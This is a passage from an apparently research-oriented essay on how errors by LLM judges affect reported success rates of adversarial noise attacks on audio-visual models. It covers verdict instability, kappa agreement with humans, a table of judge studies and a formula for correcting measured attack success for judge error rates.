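If the noise leaves the description unchanged, the judge's verdict should stay the same. Hussain and colleagues set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero for this reason, but verdicts can still vary at that setting. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges repeatedly on identical inputs at temperature zero through a cloud service. The main judge changed about 5% of its verdicts, and the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7% across judges. Those judges were choosing the better of two answers, which is often a close decision. Factual grading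 seems steadier. When Feng and colleagues ran judges of factual answers twice, the scores differed by about 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### How often judges agree with people

Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and a person each mark 70% of answers as correct, they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.76.

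*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 judge models with three human experts on 1,994 answers. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. The average kappa between an expert and gpt-oss-20b, the judge in the AVSD test, was 0.765.

Four papers compared other judges' verdicts with people's. *ListQA* (2026) tested a judge on items in factual lists, and *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested one on answers about little-known facts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) covers legal questions, and *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) covers short answers, some of them to math problems.

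| Study | Judge | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ListQA* | gpt-oss-120b | 92.8% | 0.79 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | GPT-5.6-Sol | 90.1–93.4% | 0.82–0.88 |
| *Beyond Case Law* | a language model | 88.3% | 0.74 (calculated from its counts) |
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 0.93 and 0.97 |

Judges can evidently come close to human agreement, especially on short answers. But for an attack's success rate, the direction of the errors matters more than their total. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted only 3% of the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues found that three judges that saw only the reference answers rejected 16–20% of correct answers and accepted 3–7% of wrong ones. The judge in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, however, gave slightly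 more credit than people did.

When Feng and colleagues asked a judge model for a plain yes or no, it rejected 19.8% of correct answers and accepted 2.7% of wrong ones. If the AVSD judge had the same error rates and 60% of the clean descriptions were correct, a harmless attack could have a success rate of up to about 22%. That is also the lowest success rate that Hussain and colleagues report for AVSD, for noise trained on Music-AVQA that succeeded on only 2.2% of AVQA questions. The match is partly coincidence, since the judge and the task are different. Long descriptions may also be easier to spoil than AVQA's multiple-choice answers. But without a control, nobody can tell how much of the 22% comes from the attack and how much from the judge's errors.

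### Correcting for the judge's errors

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating a judge's two error rates from a sample that people have labeled, then correcting the final score. Applied to attacks, if $m$ is the measured success rate and the clean answers in the denominator really were correct, the share of answers that the attack truly spoiled is

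$$\frac{m - r}{1 - r - s}$$

Correcting for the yes-or-no judge's error rates lowers the weaker attack's measured success rate from 22% to about 3%, and the stronger attack's from 59.5% to 51%.

In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test answers and 200 labeled ones, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected intervals almost never did. The method assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the labeled sample as on the test. Attacked descriptions may be worded more oddly than clean ones, so people would need to label some of both.

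Researchers could run a cheaper check, without human labels, by adding faint ordinary noise to the clean clips and counting how many verdicts change from correct to incorrect. With noise too quiet to hide anything in the clips, this would give a baseline for the real attack's success rate.
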